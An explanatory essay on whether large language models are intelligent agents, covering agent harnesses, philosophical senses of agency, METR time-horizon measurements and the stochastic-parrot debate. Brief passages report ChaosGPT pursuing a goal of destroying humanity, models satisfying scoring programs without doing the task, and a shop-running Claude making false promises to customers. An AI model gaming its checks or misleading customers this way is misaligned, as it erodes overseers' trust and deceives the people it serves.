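# Are large language models intelligent agents? The claim and the evidence for and against it

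## What does it mean to call a language model an agent?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on LLMs. Companies have since connected them to software that can run commands, search the web and edit files, and sell the result as "AI agents". Some work for hours without supervision.

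In philosophy, an agent is roughly something that acts, like a driver, rather than something that things merely happen to, like an empty car rolling down a hill. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether LLMs are agents, partly because they disagree about how LLMs work and partly because they disagree about what counts as an agent.

### How developers build an LLM

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary:

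P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Software draws one token from the network's probability distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. A page of text takes hundreds of these runs, called forward passes. The network's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities, and training adjusts them.

In pre-training, developers feed the network a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum conversations, and adjust its weights so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. A network trained only this way is called a base model. Predicting the next token well takes more than remembering phrases. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, give the example of a page that opens with "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue that page correctly, a network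 needs some procedure for multiplying. They also show a base model completing a story in which Linda wants a job reference from her former colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them wants and what Linda does not know.

A base model is awkward to use because the most likely continuation of a question may be another question. Developers therefore write the input as a script between a user and an "Assistant", and have the network fill in the Assistant's lines. In post-training they adjust the weights again, partly by reinforcement learning, to make preferred answers and completed tasks more probable. It is unsettled how much post-training adds. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which LLMs struggled to learn encryption schemes that were rare in their pre-training data, which suggests that post-training mostly draws out what a model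 has already learned. But they also cite a study in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

### One task, step by step

A network that only produces tokens cannot open a file without a second program around it, which engineers call a harness. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agentic LLM as an LLM plus a harness. The combination, with its tools, its memory and a rule for stopping, is an agent system.

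*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) uses a small job to describe the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. A user asks for an architecture diagram in README.md, the file that introduces a software project. The harness builds a much longer prompt around this request, adding a list of tools (for running commands on the computer, keeping a plan, and searching the web), the rules on file and network access, and the name of the current folder. Then it sends everything to the model.

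The model first outputs some reasoning and a structured piece of text that names the command tool and the command "cat README.md", which prints the contents of the file. Nothing happens on the user's computer until the harness recognises the format and runs the command. The harness then appends the printed contents to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. With the file's text in its input, the model can produce another command, such as one that writes a diagram into the file. The harness runs that too and appends the result. The cycle continues until the model produces an ordinary message instead of a tool request, in this case a report that it has added a diagram of the client/server architecture. That message ends the loop and returns control to the user. In Bolin's example, the user replies that the diagram is missing the bike shed, and the loop starts again with the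 entire history in the prompt.

The number of rounds isn't fixed in advance. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, depending on what the model outputs after each result. The model carries nothing over from one call to the next, so most of what looks like the agent's memory is a transcript of the earlier rounds. Codex keeps every request to the model "stateless", as Bolin puts it, so the harness has to resend the history each time. When the history grows too long for the model's input, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute.

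### Which part would be the agent?

Bolin calls the harness "our agent", while Van Duijn and colleagues use "agent" for the harness and the LLM together. Most users probably mean Claude or ChatGPT, the helpful character who seems to be answering. The word could therefore refer to at least three things: the trained network, the assistant character whose lines the network produces, or the whole agent system. Marks and colleagues make nearly the same distinctions. They think it is risky to ascribe beliefs and goals to the network but sensible to ascribe them to the character, just as a reader ascribes motives to David and Linda.

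A claim can be true of one candidate and false of another. "It changed the README" is true of the agent system but false of the network, which only produced text. "It remembers the bike shed" is true of the system for as long as the transcript lasts, but false of the network, whose weights don't change during the conversation. Marks and colleagues also mention a Claude model running a vending machine business that told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. The blazer and tie belong to the character, as a costume belongs to Hamlet, and not to the network or the system.

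Experimenters can deliberately make a network produce a character that misdescribes it. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers gave the model Llama 3.3 70B various roles to play and asked it about itself. In one role, it answered that it was a large language model but also an engineer. They then steered the model by shifting its internal activity along a chosen direction, in this case away from the Assistant. Its answer became "No, I am not a large language model," although it still was one. A system's description of itself is therefore at most evidence about the character.

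Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on whether the system's goals, if it has any, belong to the character or to the network underneath. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien aims of its own and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other end, the network is a neutral simulator, like an operating system, and all the goals belong to the characters it simulates. They report two observations that support different views. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 received the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. Instead of writing a poem, it continued the line as though it were part of a data file from a programming notebook. It showed neither a hidden agenda nor helpfulness, which counts against a strong shoggoth view.

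For the other observation, the researchers wrote a user's message in which a coin flip decided the task. Heads meant a dice problem, a kind of task Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. When the model completed the user's sentence about how the coin landed, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The base model showed no such bias across variants of the test. So a preference instilled by post-training affected what the model wrote even when it was writing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle the matter, and they are right, because a model could be biased in guessing a coin flip without having an aim.

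Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with "quasi-agents", which have quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires and are tied to a conversation's thread of memory. He rejects the view that users interact with the abstract model or the hardware. The hardware is a poor fit because different data centres may process successive messages in one conversation, and a single chip serves many conversations at once.

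The philosopher Jonathan Birch starts from the same arrangement and concludes that the lasting conversation partner is an illusion. He imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every appointment. Even detailed notes do not make the next doctor the same person. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of one model are unlike two doctors because the copies share every disposition. In their view, the character is a real pattern in the exchange between user and LLM, and it continues when the conversation moves to another server.

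Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, favour a different unit, one model running through one conversation, because the network's internal states carry information from token to token that the transcript doesn't record. In work they cite on rhyming, Claude was asked to follow a line ending in "grab it" and already had an internal representation of "rabbit" before it began the next line. If another model took over halfway through that line, it would receive the words written so far but not the plan, and might end on "habit". *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a scheme with six candidate units, including the collective and the lineage.

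### What the word "agent" can require

Even if everyone agreed that the candidate is the agent system, calling it an agent could still mean several things, some with stricter requirements than others.

The least demanding definition comes from computer science. In their standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig define an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators. A rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best on some measure of performance. A thermostat qualifies as an agent because it senses the temperature and switches the heating, and it even has an objective, the temperature set on its dial. The Codex loop also qualifies, with command output as its sensors and commands as its actuators. Calling an LLM system an agent in this sense is correct but not very informative, because the definition covers devices as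 simple as a thermostat.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett set a more demanding condition. People can predict what an object will do from its physics or, as they do with alarm clocks, from its design. They can also take what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the object is rational, working out what it ought to believe and desire given its situation and purpose, and predicting that it will act on those beliefs to satisfy those desires. For example, tracing a chess computer's circuits to predict its next move is hopeless, but assuming that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen works well. For Dennett, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system, regardless of how it works inside. Researchers have since proposed formal measures of how far a goal explains behaviour. The stance works for the README job, because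 an observer who assumes that the system wants a correct diagram will expect it to read the file before changing it.

Many people feel that this makes agency depend on the observer, so a stricter sense of the term concerns what causes the behaviour. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher List (2025) describes an intentional agent as an entity that can act in a goal-directed way on the basis of its own beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent how things are to be. List treats success with the intentional stance as evidence that an entity has these states, not as the definition of having them, much as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but is not the ability itself.

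On this account, a system controls an action only if one of its states makes the difference to whether the action happens. List's example is a committee member who raises an arm to vote yes. The arm would have stayed down without the intention, and would still have gone up with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. To show that an LLM system is an agent in this sense, a researcher would have to find states in it that play those roles and vary them. List thinks there are already good reasons to see many AI systems this way, but grants that an LLM may give inconsistent answers to different prompts, which one would not expect if it had stable beliefs.

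In a different tradition, based on biology, an agent is a being that maintains itself and has ends of its own because it can fail to survive. A bacterium rebuilds its own membrane and swims towards food, which is good for it regardless of what anyone else wants. Kyle Farnsworth, whom List cites, argued in 2017 that present-day robots lack free will chiefly because they are not "Kantian wholes", things whose parts exist for and by means of one another. Codex does not repair its servers or supply its own electricity, so it fails this test regardless of what it does to the README. Whether only self-generated goals should count towards agency is a separate dispute.

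In the most demanding sense, which matters to courts and moral philosophers, an agent is someone who can be held responsible for what they do. A competent adult who signs a contract meets this standard, while a sleepwalker who breaks a window does not. List says that such responsibility requires moral agency, including a capacity for moral thought, as well as the ability to choose and control one's actions. Great apes plausibly can choose and control their actions but largely lack the capacity for moral thought. An AI system could be in the same position, so showing that it acts on beliefs and desires would not shift the blame for a deleted database away from its owner or maker.

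Evidence that a system is an agent in one of these senses does not by itself show that it is an agent in the others, even those that look weaker. A bacterium maintains itself, but few people would say it has beliefs. A corporation has no body to maintain, yet List counts suitably organised corporations as agents, and the philosopher Kendy Hess, whom he quotes, also holds them morally responsible.

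### "Intelligent", and why consciousness is another matter

The claim under dispute is usually that LLMs are *intelligent* agents. "Intelligent" describes how well a system succeeds and over what range of conditions. A thermostat has one response to one kind of event. A chess computer plays superbly but can do nothing if someone changes the rules. Intelligence here means flexible success in unfamiliar conditions. If the README had been missing, had been in Portuguese, or had described a different program from the one in the folder, an intelligent system would have found a way to do the job or noticed that something was wrong. Intelligence is a matter of degree, and it can occur separately from agency. A system might answer hard questions brilliantly without having any goal, and a bacterium pursues its food with hardly any intelligence.

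Whether an agent is conscious is a further question. A being is conscious if it has experiences or, in Thomas Nagel's phrase, if there is something it is like to be that being. List argues that agency and consciousness are separate concepts, even if humans and other complex animals have both. One can describe a system that chooses and controls its actions without feeling anything, or a passive subject that feels a great deal but controls nothing. Some philosophers disagree and hold that real agency requires consciousness.

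Someone who believes that LLMs might be conscious still has to say which part might be. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Birch thinks that the only plausible candidates are a single forward pass and a physical implementation of the model. A forward pass yields one token and ends long before the harness has run "cat README.md", so if a forward pass were conscious, it would not be the same thing as the agent that did the job. Keeling and Street, who credit the character with beliefs, desires and intentions, take no position on whether it is conscious.

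### The same facts, different verdicts

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, a thermostat is an agent, but List declines to treat it as an agent that makes choices, because a mechanical description explains it just as well and more simply. Nobody disputes how a thermostat works, so no experiment on one could resolve this disagreement. Birch disagrees with Keeling and Street about chatbots in much the same way. Both sides accept that several data centres may handle one conversation, but they disagree about whether a character could persist through that.

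Some disputes about LLMs are of a different kind. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues that people instinctively take the intentional stance towards anything that talks, and that this misleads them because LLMs have no beliefs. List treats the success of the same stance as evidence of beliefs. This disagreement is partly factual, since researchers can look for internal states that track the world and guide behaviour, but part of it would remain whatever they found. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers the proposal that an LLM's words have meaning because its internal states map onto things in the world, and objects that even a real mapping would not show that the LLM performs it intentionally. It finds no strong evidence that LLMs have the kinds of agency people ascribe to them. A reader who thinks a belief is just a mapping that guides action would count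 the discovery of such a mapping as evidence that the LLM has beliefs.

Two engineers could have the complete log of the README job and every measurement of the network they wanted, and still disagree about whether the system is an agent. They agree that an internal representation of the missing diagram led to the edit, that the edit would not have happened without it, and that the system would have taken another route if the first command had failed. They also agree that the user supplied the goal and that the system had no stake in the outcome. One calls it an agent because its own states brought about the result, while the other calls it a tool because it had nothing at stake. More data would not settle this, but they could ask what they need the word for. If they are deciding which folders the system may write to, it is enough that it selects actions and that the harness carries them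 out. If the edit has broken a customer's software and someone has to pay, they need to know who can be held responsible, and the log already shows who typed the request.

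## How much does a successful demonstration prove?

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, published AutoGPT on March 30, 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. AutoGPT was a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user entered a name for the agent, a role, an objective and up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT then had the model split the objective into steps and carried them out by browsing the web and saving files, without waiting for further instructions. Codex uses the same basic loop today.

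People soon credited AutoGPT with market research, business plans and whole pieces of software, and some thought it might improve its own code. One user set up a version named ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humankind on Twitter. Many users had more mundane results. Will Knight, a reporter at *Wired*, asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address and did not get the right one. The program often repeated one sub-task endlessly, apparently because it kept no record of having finished it, and an early mistake could spoil the later steps. Users were charged for the repeated steps too, because each one required a paid call to GPT-4.

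Some of the good reports were accurate too, and one user did get a summary of the best headphones on the market. But people who had seen only that summary would have formed the opposite view of the program from people who had seen only the endless loop, and neither group would have known how often each result occurred.

Agent systems now do far larger jobs. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) mentions a web browser, a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions) and a port of a very large game, all of which would have taken people many weeks or months. The results were imperfect and the specifications were unusually exact. Like the headphones, these are also individual successes, and showing how often such systems succeed would require counting the failures too.

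### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, does this counting on a fixed set of tasks. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for a task that a model completes in half of its attempts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. Each task comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result as a success or failure. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the number of tasks at 228. To time a task, METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the model, and asks them to work as fast as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task.

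METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the influence of one very slow worker. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR had no valid measurements for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

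Next comes the model. METR's staff choose a harness, fix obvious problems on a small set of practice tasks, and run the model six times on each task in a separate test set. They review suspicious runs by hand, since a model can sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the job. Then they fit a curve to the successes and failures:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task and p is the model's chance of completing it, so p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. The slope β sets how much the odds fall each time the task length doubles, and for a given slope, a more capable model has a larger α. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β and the 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β).

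A model's two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agent systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, because someone who already knew the project might finish much sooner.

Equal steps on the scale may not be equally hard either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, which predicted results on held-out tasks better. They found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily after that. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. They estimated a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, the model AutoGPT used, so AutoGPT's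 trouble with market research is unsurprising.

### Half the time, and four times in five

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it succeeded about half the time on tasks of that length, but its chances varied widely from task to task. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company could demonstrate GPT-5 on a task from the first group as often as it liked without a failure, and the audience would learn nothing about the second group.

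Most employers would want more than 50% reliability. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 8 hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task doubles in length (in the formula, β is about 0.69). Its odds are 1 to 1 on an 8-hour task, 2 to 1 (67%) on a 4-hour task, and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 2-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Its 99% horizon, where the odds are 99 to 1, is just under 5 minutes.

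Real models show a similar gap. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet as roughly 55 minutes at 50% success and 20 minutes at 80%. In *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, tdo (2025) lists 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes for GPT-5, a ratio of more than five. The 99% horizon would matter most to someone who wants to leave a system unsupervised with customer data, but METR does not publish one, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

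### The November 2026 results

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest evaluations of public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of them from the news outlet The Information. By that account, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of task is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer each year. In March 2025, the best model could finish tasks that take a person about an hour.

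The rate of growth is better established than any single horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, estimates the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had been running out of long tasks, and in January 2026 it enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 took people 8 hours or more (METR, 2026). By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks extend the range, but Faisal reports that most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

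Errors in the human times affect the length of the time horizons much more than their rate of growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with that uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between one person and another, would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Counting the people who failed would lengthen the horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, that could still bias the doubling time.

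The models did worse on other METR tasks that call for judgment. One task was to design new tests of AI that METR's researchers could use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful, and models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. A year earlier every model was clearly below METR's bar for test design, but Claude Opus 5.5 has now reached "borderline above the bar".

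Companies' records of ordinary work suggest shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at how the company's own researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents were improving quickly, but they succeeded about half the time only on tasks of a few hours, well short of a work week. Success also depended heavily on the kind of task, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.

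In the sharpest criticism, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 and 9 minutes. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is useful, but it does not show that METR measured its own tasks wrongly. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and a factor of 41 is well within that range. It is a mistake to read a horizon for self-contained software tasks as a horizon for jobs. Researchers and businesspeople do read it that way, reposting the chart as a sign that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

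### From one success to a general claim

Suppose a company releases a genuine video of its agent system building a working website. A viewer would still need several more facts to know whether the system can build websites.

One question is how the company chose the website. If it picked a kind of site that the system always handles correctly, the video is like a demonstration of GPT-5 on the tasks it never fails.

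The number of attempts matters more than people tend to expect. If a system succeeds 5% of the time, it has about a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row (0.95^20), and so about a 64% chance of producing at least one success to film. With 59 attempts, the chance of at least one success passes 95%.

A good system that succeeds 80% of the time is 16 times as likely to succeed in a single attempt, announced in advance, as a poor one that succeeds 5% of the time. But if each system gets 20 attempts and the company releases a video of only the best, the good system will almost certainly have a success to show, and the poor one will have one 64% of the time. The good system is then only about 1.6 times as likely to have a success to show, so the video hardly helps a viewer tell which system made it.

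The calculation assumes that each attempt is independent of the others. If a task is beyond a system, 20 attempts will give 20 failures. But the company can get the same effect by trying 20 different websites, and a crowd of users can get it unintentionally if each tries once and only those who succeed post about it. Cotra gives figures that show how many more tasks a system can complete at least once than it can complete reliably. METR's collection then had 19 software engineering tasks that would take people more than 8 hours by METR's estimates. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and 4 reliably. Someone could make an honest video of each of the 14, but 10 of the videos would show tasks that the model didn't complete reliably.

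Taking the best of 20 attempts is sometimes reasonable. An engineer with a good automatic test can run a system 20 times and keep the version that passes. This works only if checking takes little effort and the failures do no damage, so it would be a poor way to send emails to customers, who would receive the failed attempts too.

Human help can be hard to see. In Bolin's README example, the user noticed that the diagram had no bike shed and told the system. If a later version includes the shed, the user deserves part of the credit. People also help when they rephrase a request until it works or stop a run that is going wrong. OpenAI's figures are informative because they count tasks that agents finished without such help.

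How much a demonstration proves also depends on what counted as success. Developers can train models by reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, and Epoch AI, a research group, found the recent speed-up in AI progress concentrated in programming and mathematics, where that is possible. Benchmarks favour the same kinds of task for the same reason. When METR had work scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test, agents' performance dropped substantially. Epoch also tested six models on its own work tasks, and none of them, including the two with the highest scores on its index of benchmarks, met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

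Finally, a success needs a comparison. If a website builder with fixed templates would have produced the same site, the video is poor evidence of intelligence. Running the same model outside the loop would show whether the tools and repeated steps contributed anything.

### A conjecture and a shop

In early November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in the theory of quantum computing. For most random inputs, the theorem rules out a quantum computer that answers yes-or-no questions about the data with exponentially fewer reads than a classical computer needs. *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026), an article in The Quantum Insider, reports that the company's research system, using a non-public Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

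Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had stated long before exactly what someone would have to prove, so the system did not have to decide that the question was worth asking. We know from "the third day" how long the successful run took, but not how many other problems the system might have failed on. The checking was very strict. Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, certified the proof, and Aaronson writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts have gone through it and understood it.

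With a check like that, a proof found on the thousandth try is as valid as one found on the first, though the number of attempts still matters for claims about how reliably the system proves hard conjectures. A system that succeeds 5% of the time might build a working website by luck, but nobody gets a proof like this by luck, and a system that solved one such problem in a thousand would still be remarkable. The comparison with humans is also strong, because experts had not solved the problem.

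Success in running a shop is harder to judge. The Claude model that promised deliveries in a navy blazer was part of Project Vend, a trial that Anthropic ran at its San Francisco office with the company Andon Labs. In the first run, in spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed a small self-service shop for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. In later runs, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better tools for tracking stock and customers, another model acted as chief executive, and the shop rarely had a week with a loss.

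Anthropic published the bad first run as well as the better later ones, so it didn't report only its successes. But it chose an unusual setting, a shop whose customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed testing its manager. People did the physical work, including restocking. The shop's balance is easy to check, but a good month may be due as much to the customers as to the manager. The comparison between runs is the weakest part of the evidence because the model, the tools and the management all changed, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the newer models. A second shop with the same tools and a simple rule, such as always charging 30% above cost, would have helped to separate these effects.

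### More code, fewer extra releases

Even a reliable success at one task may have a small effect on the larger job that the task belongs to. MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a study of programmers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. The study found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

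If both figures held for the same group of programmers, the group would be producing 2.8 times as much code activity for 1.3 times as many releases, or more than twice as much activity per release. Some of the extra code may be experiments or quality improvements that a count of releases misses. Coding may also never have been the slowest part of the work. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the code and take responsibility for shipping it, and if those steps take as long as before, faster coding only adds to the work waiting for them. A demonstration of an agent system writing a feature in ten minutes is therefore good evidence that it can write features quickly, but weaker evidence that a company using it will finish more products.

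### What success leaves open about goals

A success is evidence of competence, meaning what a system is able to do. One success establishes that a system can sometimes do a task, provided that luck, human help and a remembered answer are all unlikely. A failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a better harness or another attempt might have worked. Success across many unfamiliar tasks also shows flexibility, which is what "intelligent" means in "intelligent agent". METR's results and the Aaronson-Ambainis proof therefore support the word "intelligent" quite directly, at least for work with checkable answers.

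We learn less from successful demonstrations about whether the models are agents than about whether they are intelligent. In METR's tests, the instructions supply the goal, and either a scoring program or a person decides whether the system has met it. A system would pass if an internal representation of the finished work guided its choices, but it would also pass without one if it had learned which step usually comes next. The score alone doesn't show whether this kind of pattern completion could be enough for tasks this hard.

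Even success at a task that takes days may not settle the matter, because a system might complete it without any one model holding on to the goal. People can divide a month-long software project into pieces and hand them to different workers, and Cotra suggests that agent systems may be able to do the same, with some models acting as managers and others as workers. If the project's records are good enough, no single agent needs a complete picture of it, and its goal might exist mainly in a written plan.

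Shorter tasks may be better evidence because they can be harder to divide. METR's typical multi-hour task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A system that finishes such a task has kept adjusting its actions to reach the outcome as the situation changed. This behavior is goal-directed in a modest sense, so the intentional stance is useful for predicting what the system will try next.

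Failures can be just as ambiguous. When the model managing the shop gave away discounts, it may have understood business poorly, or its training to be helpful may have outweighed its instruction to make a profit. Either would produce the same loss. An experimenter could distinguish the two by asking the model to calculate what each discount would cost, then checking whether it still gave the discount after answering correctly.

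## Is what language models do only pattern completion?

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-known argument that language models only complete patterns. GPT-3, the leading model at the time, only continued text and had no tools, but sceptics still apply the argument to today's agents.

### The stochastic parrot argument

The argument has five steps:

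1. A language pairs forms, such as sounds or marks on a page, with meanings.
2. A language model's training data contains only the forms, so the model has no access to the meanings.
3. People who communicate intend to get something across, and they keep track of what their listener knows and believes.
4. A model's training never includes sharing thoughts with a listener. Its text therefore rests on no such intention, no model of the reader and no model of the world.
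5. People are so used to finding a mind behind fluent text that they read meaning into it anyway, and the coherence they see is their own contribution.

Bender and colleagues conclude that a language model stitches together sequences of words from its training data, according to how they tend to combine, but "without any reference to meaning". They call such a system a stochastic parrot ("stochastic" means involving chance).

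The claim that readers read meaning into a model's text is plausible, and it is a good reason to distrust the feeling of talking to someone. But people read meaning into a friend's letter in the same way, so the habit can't show that a text has no meaning behind it. The argument depends mostly on the inference that a system trained on form has no access to meaning.

Bender and Koller had defended that step with a thought experiment, which van Duijn and colleagues recount. Two people on separate islands talk through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and begins to impersonate one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when the other islander asks for help against a bear, it can't help because it has never encountered anything the words refer to.

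Some philosophers and linguists reply that much of the meaning of "justice" or "prime number" lies in its relations to other concepts, which a reader can learn from text. Others point out that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any contact with it, because they belong to a community that uses the name. A model trained on that community's writing might refer to the galaxy in the same way. Agent systems also get some of the feedback that the octopus lacked. An agent that deletes a file and then fails to open it has learned something about deleting, although mostly through more text.

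These replies may never persuade a determined sceptic. The claim that training on form can't produce a model of the world is easier to settle, because researchers can train a network on form alone and examine its internal representations.

### Recall, blending and procedure

"Pattern completion" can mean very different things. Suppose a model correctly continues "347 × 28 =" with 9,716. It may have *recalled* the answer because the same problem appeared in its training data. It may have *blended* familiar cases. If its training data included 350 × 28 = 9,800 and many products of numbers ending in 7 and 8, it could pick a number a little under 9,800 that ends in 6, but 9,736 would fit just as well. Or it may have applied a *general procedure*, such as long multiplication, that it learned from thousands of worked examples.

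Recalling memorized answers fails as soon as the numbers are new. Blending similar examples works near familiar cases and gets worse further away. A general procedure works for any numbers, apart from slips in carrying it out. A child who learned long multiplication from a textbook also picked up a pattern from text, and nobody concludes that the child can't multiply. If intelligence is flexible success in unfamiliar conditions, the system described by the parrot argument, which only recalls and blends, lacks it, but a system that has learned general procedures from text may have it.

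The same model can do all three, and the boundaries between them are not sharp. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study that found LLMs did arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many internal representations that each handled a narrow numerical pattern. This method is closer to blending than to long multiplication, although enough narrow rules could cover most of the sums people ask for.

### Familiar problems with new numbers

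An experimenter can test whether a model is recalling an answer or working it out by changing a familiar problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) did this in *GSM-Symbolic* with GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school maths questions that had probably leaked into training data. They turned 100 of the questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. In further versions they added two extra conditions, or a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer.

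In one question with such a remark, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Blending would produce this error, because the numbers in a school problem usually all have to be used in the calculation.

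Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of them.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two added conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

"GSM-Symbolic: Understanding the Limitations of Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models" suggests that LLMs can't reason logically and instead try to copy reasoning steps from their training data. Changing the numbers in math problems lowered accuracy more than changing the names, which fits that explanation. But GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell when both changed.

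Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-ran the test on 20 of the smaller models. All 50 versions of a question share its difficulty, so 5,000 answers carry less information than answers to 5,000 unrelated questions would. When the analysis accounted for this, only 8 of the 20 models performed significantly differently on the new versions. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, and for 4 of those 8 models the larger numbers were enough to account for the drop.

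The researchers then changed the worked examples in the prompt to see what had gone wrong in each model. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it wrote a short Python program to do the sums, so its weakness was probably arithmetic. Copying learned patterns seemed the best explanation in only two of the models. Długosz and colleagues did not repeat the test with irrelevant remarks. The large drops in that test remain the strongest evidence that the models of 2024 relied on blending.

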